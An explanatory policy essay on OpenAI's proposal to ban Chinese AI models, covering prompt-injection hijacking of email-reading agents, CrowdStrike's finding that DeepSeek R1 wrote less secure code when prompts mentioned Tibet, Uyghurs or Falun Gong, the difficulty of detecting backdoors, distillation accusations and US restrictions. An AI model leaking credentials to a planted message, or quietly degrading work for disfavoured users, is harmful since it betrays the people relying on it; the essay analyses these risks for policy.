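For the hospital, hijacking matters much more than jailbreaks. Its nurses are unlikely to ask for help with a chemical weapon, and a criminal who wants that help can download the weights regardless of the rules the hospital's cloud company follows. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. But if the hospital lets a DeepSeek agent read its email, an outsider could send a message that tricks the agent into giving away passwords. Such an attack could work on the app's model or either downloaded copy, and it is the main way a copy that cannot contact DeepSeek could still leak patients' data. The hospital could reduce the danger by limiting what the agent can do.

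This is a good reason for a hospital to be careful with DeepSeek, but not a good reason to ban every PRC-produced model. CAISI tried publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, and none ever worked. A rule requiring a minimum score on such tests would exclude weak models, including American ones, and let the hospital use the others.

### Censorship and sabotage

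DeepSeek's models also censor their answers and repeat official Chinese positions, even when run from downloaded weights. NIST reported that they echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rate for V3.1 as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for American models. This would matter far more to a school teaching Chinese history than to a hospital summarizing blood tests.

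*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American security company CrowdStrike, found censorship apparently spilling over into unrelated work. The researchers gave 50 programming tasks to R1 and varied irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location. They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, for 30,250 prompts in all. Another AI model graded the code for security flaws and agreed with a human grader 91% of the time on a sample of 85 answers.

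R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt contained no such details. Its code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning.

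The Tibet figure probably overstates the effect, because it rests on 250 answers and was the largest increase among many combinations. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss as chance, since the subjects that led to worse code are ones Beijing considers sensitive. The model's outward behavior closely resembles that of a model with a backdoor, because it behaves normally until a trigger appears and then writes worse code.

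CrowdStrike nevertheless thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that R1 had learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad while learning to follow the party line, and that this association affected the code it wrote. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence better than sabotage does. A saboteur would want a reliable effect and a trigger that nobody would guess. But R1 usually wrote acceptable code even when the prompt mentioned Tibet, and the triggers were among the first words a suspicious researcher would try.

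None of these tests found deliberate sabotage. That is mildly reassuring at best, because most were not designed to look for it, and a well-made backdoor would probably have gone undetected in all of them. The hospital could not rule out a backdoor in an American model either, so it would have to decide which developer, and which government behind that developer, it trusts more. That uncertainty may be enough reason to avoid Chinese models in a power grid or an army, but probably not for summarizing notes on a server with no internet connection when a doctor checks the results.

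### Intellectual property

Three different worries sit behind OpenAI's phrase "the risk of IP theft", and the ban would do little about any of them.

Lehane was most explicit about the theft of model weights and chip designs from data centers. When the hospital runs DeepSeek's weights in an American cloud, the model reads notes and writes summaries within the space the hospital rents. It has no access to other customers' files or to chip designs. A Chinese model could help a thief if the cloud company's engineers used it as an agent with access to their internal systems, and someone hijacked it or had planted a backdoor in it. A rule about which models may have access to those systems would address that risk, and banning customers from running Chinese models would add little protection.

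Lehane also worried about models that explain to users how to steal intellectual property. The app or either downloaded copy could do this, but the risk depends on the user, and a hospital is unlikely to try. Someone who wanted to steal intellectual property could use the app or run a smaller version of R1 at home, and OpenAI's condition would not affect either.

The submission left out distillation, the practice that American companies have complained about most. To distill a rival's model, a developer sends it many questions and collects the answers. In the January 2025 NPR interview that Michigan Public carried, Lehane had said only that OpenAI was looking into whether DeepSeek had done this.

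By 2026 the accusations were much firmer. In February OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, including sending requests through third parties to hide their origin. Later that month Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek.

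The US government then made accusations of its own. In July, a senior White House official said Moonshot had covertly copied Anthropic's most advanced model to build its Kimi K3, according to Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026). In September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting the abilities of American models, according to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026).

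China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless the next day. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) reported the response for the state-run Global Times in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

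The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary. DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into smaller models and gave them away. But the Americans object specifically to extracting a competitor's abilities through disguised accounts and against its terms of service. Calling distillation normal does not answer that objection. "Theft" may still be the wrong legal term. US copyright law does not protect text a machine wrote without a human author, so a company in OpenAI's position would probably have a better case for breach of contract.

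It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic can see suspicious accounts and count their requests, but they cannot see how the answers were used in training. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly points out that the published figures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek owes its success to distillation.

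Whatever its scale, distillation harms American developers, not the hospital, however it runs the model. It happens before the Chinese model is released, when someone queries an American model. OpenAI and Anthropic can fight it by checking who their customers are and blocking suspicious accounts. That will not stop all of it, because Chinese developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with American models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as much harder to close.

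A ban on using the finished model would come too late to prevent the copying, but it could make copying less profitable by shrinking the model's market. OpenAI's version would be poorly suited even to that purpose, because DeepSeek gives its weights away and charges software developers for its hosted service, and a condition on other companies' data centers would not affect that service.

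## Who would gain from a ban, and what the US government did

Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to their cloud services in January 2025, so a business could rent it there without dealing with DeepSeek. OpenAI's condition would have ended these rentals in every data center the rule covered, and some of the customers would presumably have bought from OpenAI instead. The condition would have harmed OpenAI very little, since it runs its own models, but the cloud companies would have lost a product and their customers a cheap option.

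Other developers might have gained more than OpenAI. Many people chose R1 because they could download and modify it, and OpenAI had not released the weights of a major language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Meta and the French company Mistral, which published weights, offered closer substitutes.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics were suspicious partly because of what else OpenAI wanted. Lehane connected nearly every major request in the submission to China.

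| OpenAI's request | The connection to China |
|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws, with 781 bills already proposed that year | States can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the same works whatever the law says |
| Faster government purchasing | China has ambitious plans for AI in its own administration and military |
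| Help with financing and building data centers | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects the Chinese Communist Party backs |

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were both using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek became known. Copyright is the clearest example. SiliconANGLE noted that several newspapers were already suing OpenAI when Lehane wrote that the AI race would be "effectively over" if American companies lost fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a license. DeepSeek's success does little to support that claim. Lehane judged R1 to be at best on par with several American models, and American companies had trained those models while the copyright question was still unsettled.

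Two analysts who spoke to GZERO Media thought OpenAI's motive was commercial. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group called the references to Chinese models a "competitive play" by a company under pressure to cut prices. Laura Caroli of CSIS, a Washington think tank, acknowledged that DeepSeek had safety and privacy problems but thought OpenAI was using national security to advance its commercial goals.

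The Internet Governance Project accused OpenAI of presenting protectionism as a defense of democracy. Lehane had defined "democratic AI" as including a free market with fair competition, and freedom for developers to use AI tools as they choose. His later proposal to ban DeepSeek's models contradicted that definition. But countries with free markets often restrict products they consider dangerous, so whether the ban was justified still depends on how dangerous the models are.

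The project also predicted that treating Chinese software as a security threat would lead to restrictions on products ranging from home routers to cars. That prediction has held up fairly well. In 2026, for example, the Federal Communications Commission barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, a measure widely seen as aimed at China (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*).

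Mowshowitz compared the proposal to the Jones Act, a 1920 law that requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be built in the United States and owned and crewed by Americans. Critics blame the law for making American shipping expensive and American shipbuilding uncompetitive. He feared that a ban on Chinese models would likewise weaken the industry it protected. The head of the Saudi oil company Aramco had just praised DeepSeek's effect on the company's operations, and Mowshowitz thought American developers should respond by offering Aramco something better.

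The comparison with the Jones Act is imperfect, because the Act shields shipbuilders from nearly all foreign competition, whereas under a ban American AI developers would still have had to compete with each other and with Mistral. But DeepSeek was pushing prices down unusually hard, and customers would have lost some of that benefit.

Critics also accused OpenAI of hypocrisy about distillation. The Internet Governance Project quoted a TechCrunch reader who found it ironic that OpenAI objected to others training on its models' outputs while defending its own training on other people's work. OpenAI can point to the disguised accounts and broken terms of service, but many publishers' terms also forbid scraping, and their authors never agreed to let OpenAI train on their work. If learning from a published article creates "something wholly new", as Lehane argued in defense of fair use, it is hard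 to see why learning from a chatbot's answer would be theft.

### Replies to the charge

A company that profits from a safety rule may still be right that people need it, and companies often know a great deal about their rivals' products. Platformer's columnist disclosed having a partner who works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but that does not make the column wrong. OpenAI's commercial motive matters most where it asked readers to take its word, as when it called DeepSeek state-controlled, and much less where outsiders can test its claims, as they can with jailbreaks and hijacking.

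OpenAI was also responding to a White House request for ideas that would "enhance America's position as an AI powerhouse" and prevent burdensome regulation. The writer John Pressman made this point in what Mowshowitz considered the best defense of the submission. The request explains why Lehane wrote so much about beating China, but it is no reason to think that banning Chinese models would help.

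OpenAI's strongest defense is that its plan would have given many countries easier access to American chips. This is true of Poland, which Biden's rule had put in the middle tier and OpenAI would probably have moved to the top one. Germany was already in the top tier and faced no cap on chips, so the plan would have given it little except a new restriction on the models its data centers could run.

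### What Anthropic and Meta asked for

Anthropic (2025) sent its proposals to the White House on 6 March, a week before OpenAI did. It also used DeepSeek as a warning, but it was mainly worried about biological weapons. Platformer quotes Anthropic's finding that R1 answered most questions about weaponizing biology, even when the questioner was clearly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct national security threat. It wanted the government to be able to test powerful models quickly, whether foreign or American.

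Anthropic repeated this assessment in written answers after a House hearing in June 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). The company found that an updated R1 was about six months behind the best American models in most areas and posed no materially new national security risk, although the model often complied with harmful requests.

*Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reported that Anthropic also wanted tighter controls on chips. One target was the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits on exports to China. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* explains that the H20 is good at generating text, which matters for training reasoning models like R1. Such a model writes many attempts at a problem, and training reinforces the ones that succeed, so the process requires generating a lot of text.

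Meta drew nearly the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. It feared that the US government might restrict exports of its open-weight Llama models, and argued in the submission it shared with Platformer that such controls would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard on which the world builds AI. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention that Chinese researchers had used Llama to build military applications.

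OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all wanted policies that suited their businesses. Tighter chip controls would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Meta needed freedom to export open models. But the testing Anthropic proposed would also have covered its own models. OpenAI proposed government testing too, which would have been voluntary for American companies, but its ban would have applied only to Chinese competitors.

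### Security or protection

One way to tell a security rule from a protectionist one is whether it would treat an American model with the same flaw the same way. Under OpenAI's proposal, a data center could have kept running Llama, even though Llama did almost as badly as R1 on the jailbreak test Lehane cited. Nobody can rule out a backdoor in an American model either. The only one of OpenAI's concerns that depends on nationality is that Chinese officials can give a company secret orders it has little hope of challenging in court. That concern could justify treating Chinese models differently, at least where sabotage would do serious harm.

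A narrower rule might provide the same security. Lehane's warning about manipulated models concerned "critical infrastructure and other high-risk use cases". A rule for power grids and hospitals' control systems would address it without stopping a shop from using R1 to write product descriptions. Governments could also keep DeepSeek's app off official devices and require any model that reads outsiders' emails to pass a hijacking test.

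OpenAI's broader condition would have had some advantages. A cloud company may not know which of its customers run critical systems, and a small software firm's code can end up in a power station. A flat ban is also easier to enforce than a list of uses. But OpenAI's condition would not have covered DeepSeek's app and would have stopped many harmless uses, so the narrower rules look better both for security and for avoiding needless restrictions.

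### What Washington did in 2025

Several governments had restricted DeepSeek before OpenAI wrote to the White House. Texas was the first American state to ban it from government devices. New York followed on 10 February 2025 and Virginia a day later, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked it on their computers the same month. These bans covered the hosted service, where the privacy risk is clearest, and left private citizens free to use it.

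OpenAI's proposal lost its legal basis on 13 May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would rescind the AI diffusion rule. The bureau complained that the rule had relegated dozens of countries to second-tier status, which was close to OpenAI's own objection. But OpenAI had wanted to keep the tiers and attach conditions to them. Its proposed ban on Chinese models applied to Tier I data centers, a category that would not exist without the tiers.

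The bureau also warned companies that day that using Huawei's Ascend chips, even outside the United States, could violate American export controls. It reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology and without the necessary license. The warning was a step toward the global ban on Huawei chips that OpenAI had requested. The same reasoning would be hard to apply to model weights.

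The White House's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July and reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains no general ban on Chinese models. It directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test them for censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to look for backdoors in foreign models used in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy. It also encourages American developers to release open-weight models, so that the world has good alternatives to Chinese ones.

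The plan comes closest to OpenAI's proposed ban in a passage on data centers. It says that America's AI computing "stack" should consist of American products, and that the energy and telecommunications systems supporting AI should be free of foreign adversaries' technology, including software. Officials could read this as barring a DeepSeek model from a power company's control room, but it would be hard to read it as barring a cloud customer in Germany from using one.

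OpenAI got some of what it wanted from the White House's AI Action Plan, including the tests for backdoors and a push to export American AI. However, the plan drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026), and many other companies wanted similar things. The plan did not directly address copyright, but Trump sided with the AI companies when he presented it, saying that China does not pay for every article its models read (quoted in Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues, *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*).

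OpenAI did not repeat its request for a ban when it wrote to the same White House office in October 2025. Lehane (2025) wrote mostly about electricity and proposed that the US add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year to keep up with China. On foreign AI, he asked only that the government publish comparisons of models and advise its purchasing officials and the operators of critical infrastructure. This request was much closer to the narrower rules than his March proposal was.

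### Bills in Congress

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology, which might have made it a crime for an American to download DeepSeek's R1 model. A House bill introduced in February would have banned DeepSeek only from federal devices. In June, members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. It would have required the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which assesses risks in government technology, to list AI from adversary countries for federal agencies to avoid.

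In December 2025 Congress included a narrower measure in its annual defense act. Section 6604, reproduced in AGORA's *Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems*, gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run. The standards had to allow exceptions for research and national security. The section applies to "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", so it probably does not cover a DeepSeek model that an agency has downloaded and runs itself.

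Officials did not always treat Chinese developers more harshly than American ones. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Axios's *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) criticized the Pentagon for not putting similar restrictions on Anthropic's Chinese rivals. That contrast weakened in July.

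### The 2026 order

On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The public learned of the order only after the department filed a notice on 19 October and published it the next day in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026).

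The department acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law lets the Federal Acquisition Security Council investigate a supplier and recommend excluding it. The secretaries of homeland security and defense and the Director of National Intelligence can each issue an order based on its recommendation (Morgan Lewis, *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order*, 2025). The first such order, in 2025, excluded Acronis AG, a Swiss data-protection company, from intelligence contracts.

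Most of the department's reasons concern the hosted service, judging by the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has broad power to access private companies' systems. The service collects personal information, and officials who type in sensitive material could end up sending it to Beijing. The department also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Its only claim about the models themselves was that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

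The department called DeepSeek "a foreign, privately-owned company" instead of adopting OpenAI's description. It based its case on what Chinese law permits, which is the stronger argument.

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Suppose an American company sells an agency a chatbot that runs R1 on servers in Virginia. The chatbot would send nothing to DeepSeek, so most of the department's reasons would not apply, but the agency would still have to remove it. The best justification for this part of the order is that the model might contain a backdoor or other hidden flaw, but the department offered less evidence for this than for any of its other reasons.

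*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that agencies may struggle to find such products. Developers can modify R1's weights and rename the result, and a supplier may not know which model underlies a component it bought. The wording is also unclear in borderline cases, and could conceivably cover an ordinary program whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code.

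To keep a DeepSeek product, an agency must apply in writing for an exception within 60 days of the order and give a compelling reason, such as harm to an essential function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, decides whether to grant it. If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. Agencies may have received the order earlier, but a supplier that first read about it in October would have been too late to ask its government customers to apply.

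The order does not apply to national security systems or to systems that hold the most tightly restricted intelligence. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The order also does not cover Chinese developers unrelated to DeepSeek, such as Alibaba. It therefore overlaps very little with any reading of OpenAI's request.

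| Use | General ban | Condition on data centers | Condition, harmful models only | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A federal tax official uses DeepSeek's app at work | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| A German cloud company offers R1 to businesses | Barred | Barred | Barred if R1 counts as harmful | Allowed |
| The German company offers a model from Alibaba | Barred | Barred | Barred if the model counts as harmful | Allowed |
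| An American runs R1 on a computer at home | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

There is no public evidence that OpenAI's request led to the order. In its footnotes, the department cites DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and an analysis of the iPhone app, among other sources. State governments had reached similar conclusions about their own devices before OpenAI wrote its submission. The department also does not seem to have relied on the government's distillation accusations, which came out in September, after the date on the order.

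### China's response

The response to the order in Fortune's article came from the Chinese government, although the headline said that DeepSeek had fired back. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "overstretching" the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade, and would protect its companies' rights. DeepSeek did not immediately comment, according to Chan.

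Mao's objection is stronger against a ban on private use than against this order. Governments routinely decide which software their own staff may use, and DeepSeek confirms in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China. Mao did not address that point. The objection is stronger against the rule on third-party products, for which the department could cite only a possible danger.

Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen in mid-November, and AI was expected to be on the agenda. Diplomacy had affected restrictions on Chinese technology earlier in the year. In February, before another planned meeting between them, the administration reportedly shelved several measures, including a ban on China Telecom's American operations. The Pentagon also withdrew a newly published list that named Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese military companies (*Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From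 Federal US Government List*, 2026). Some officials have nevertheless wanted to go further than the order, and Tom's Hardware has reported a renewed push within the administration to ban Chinese models more widely.
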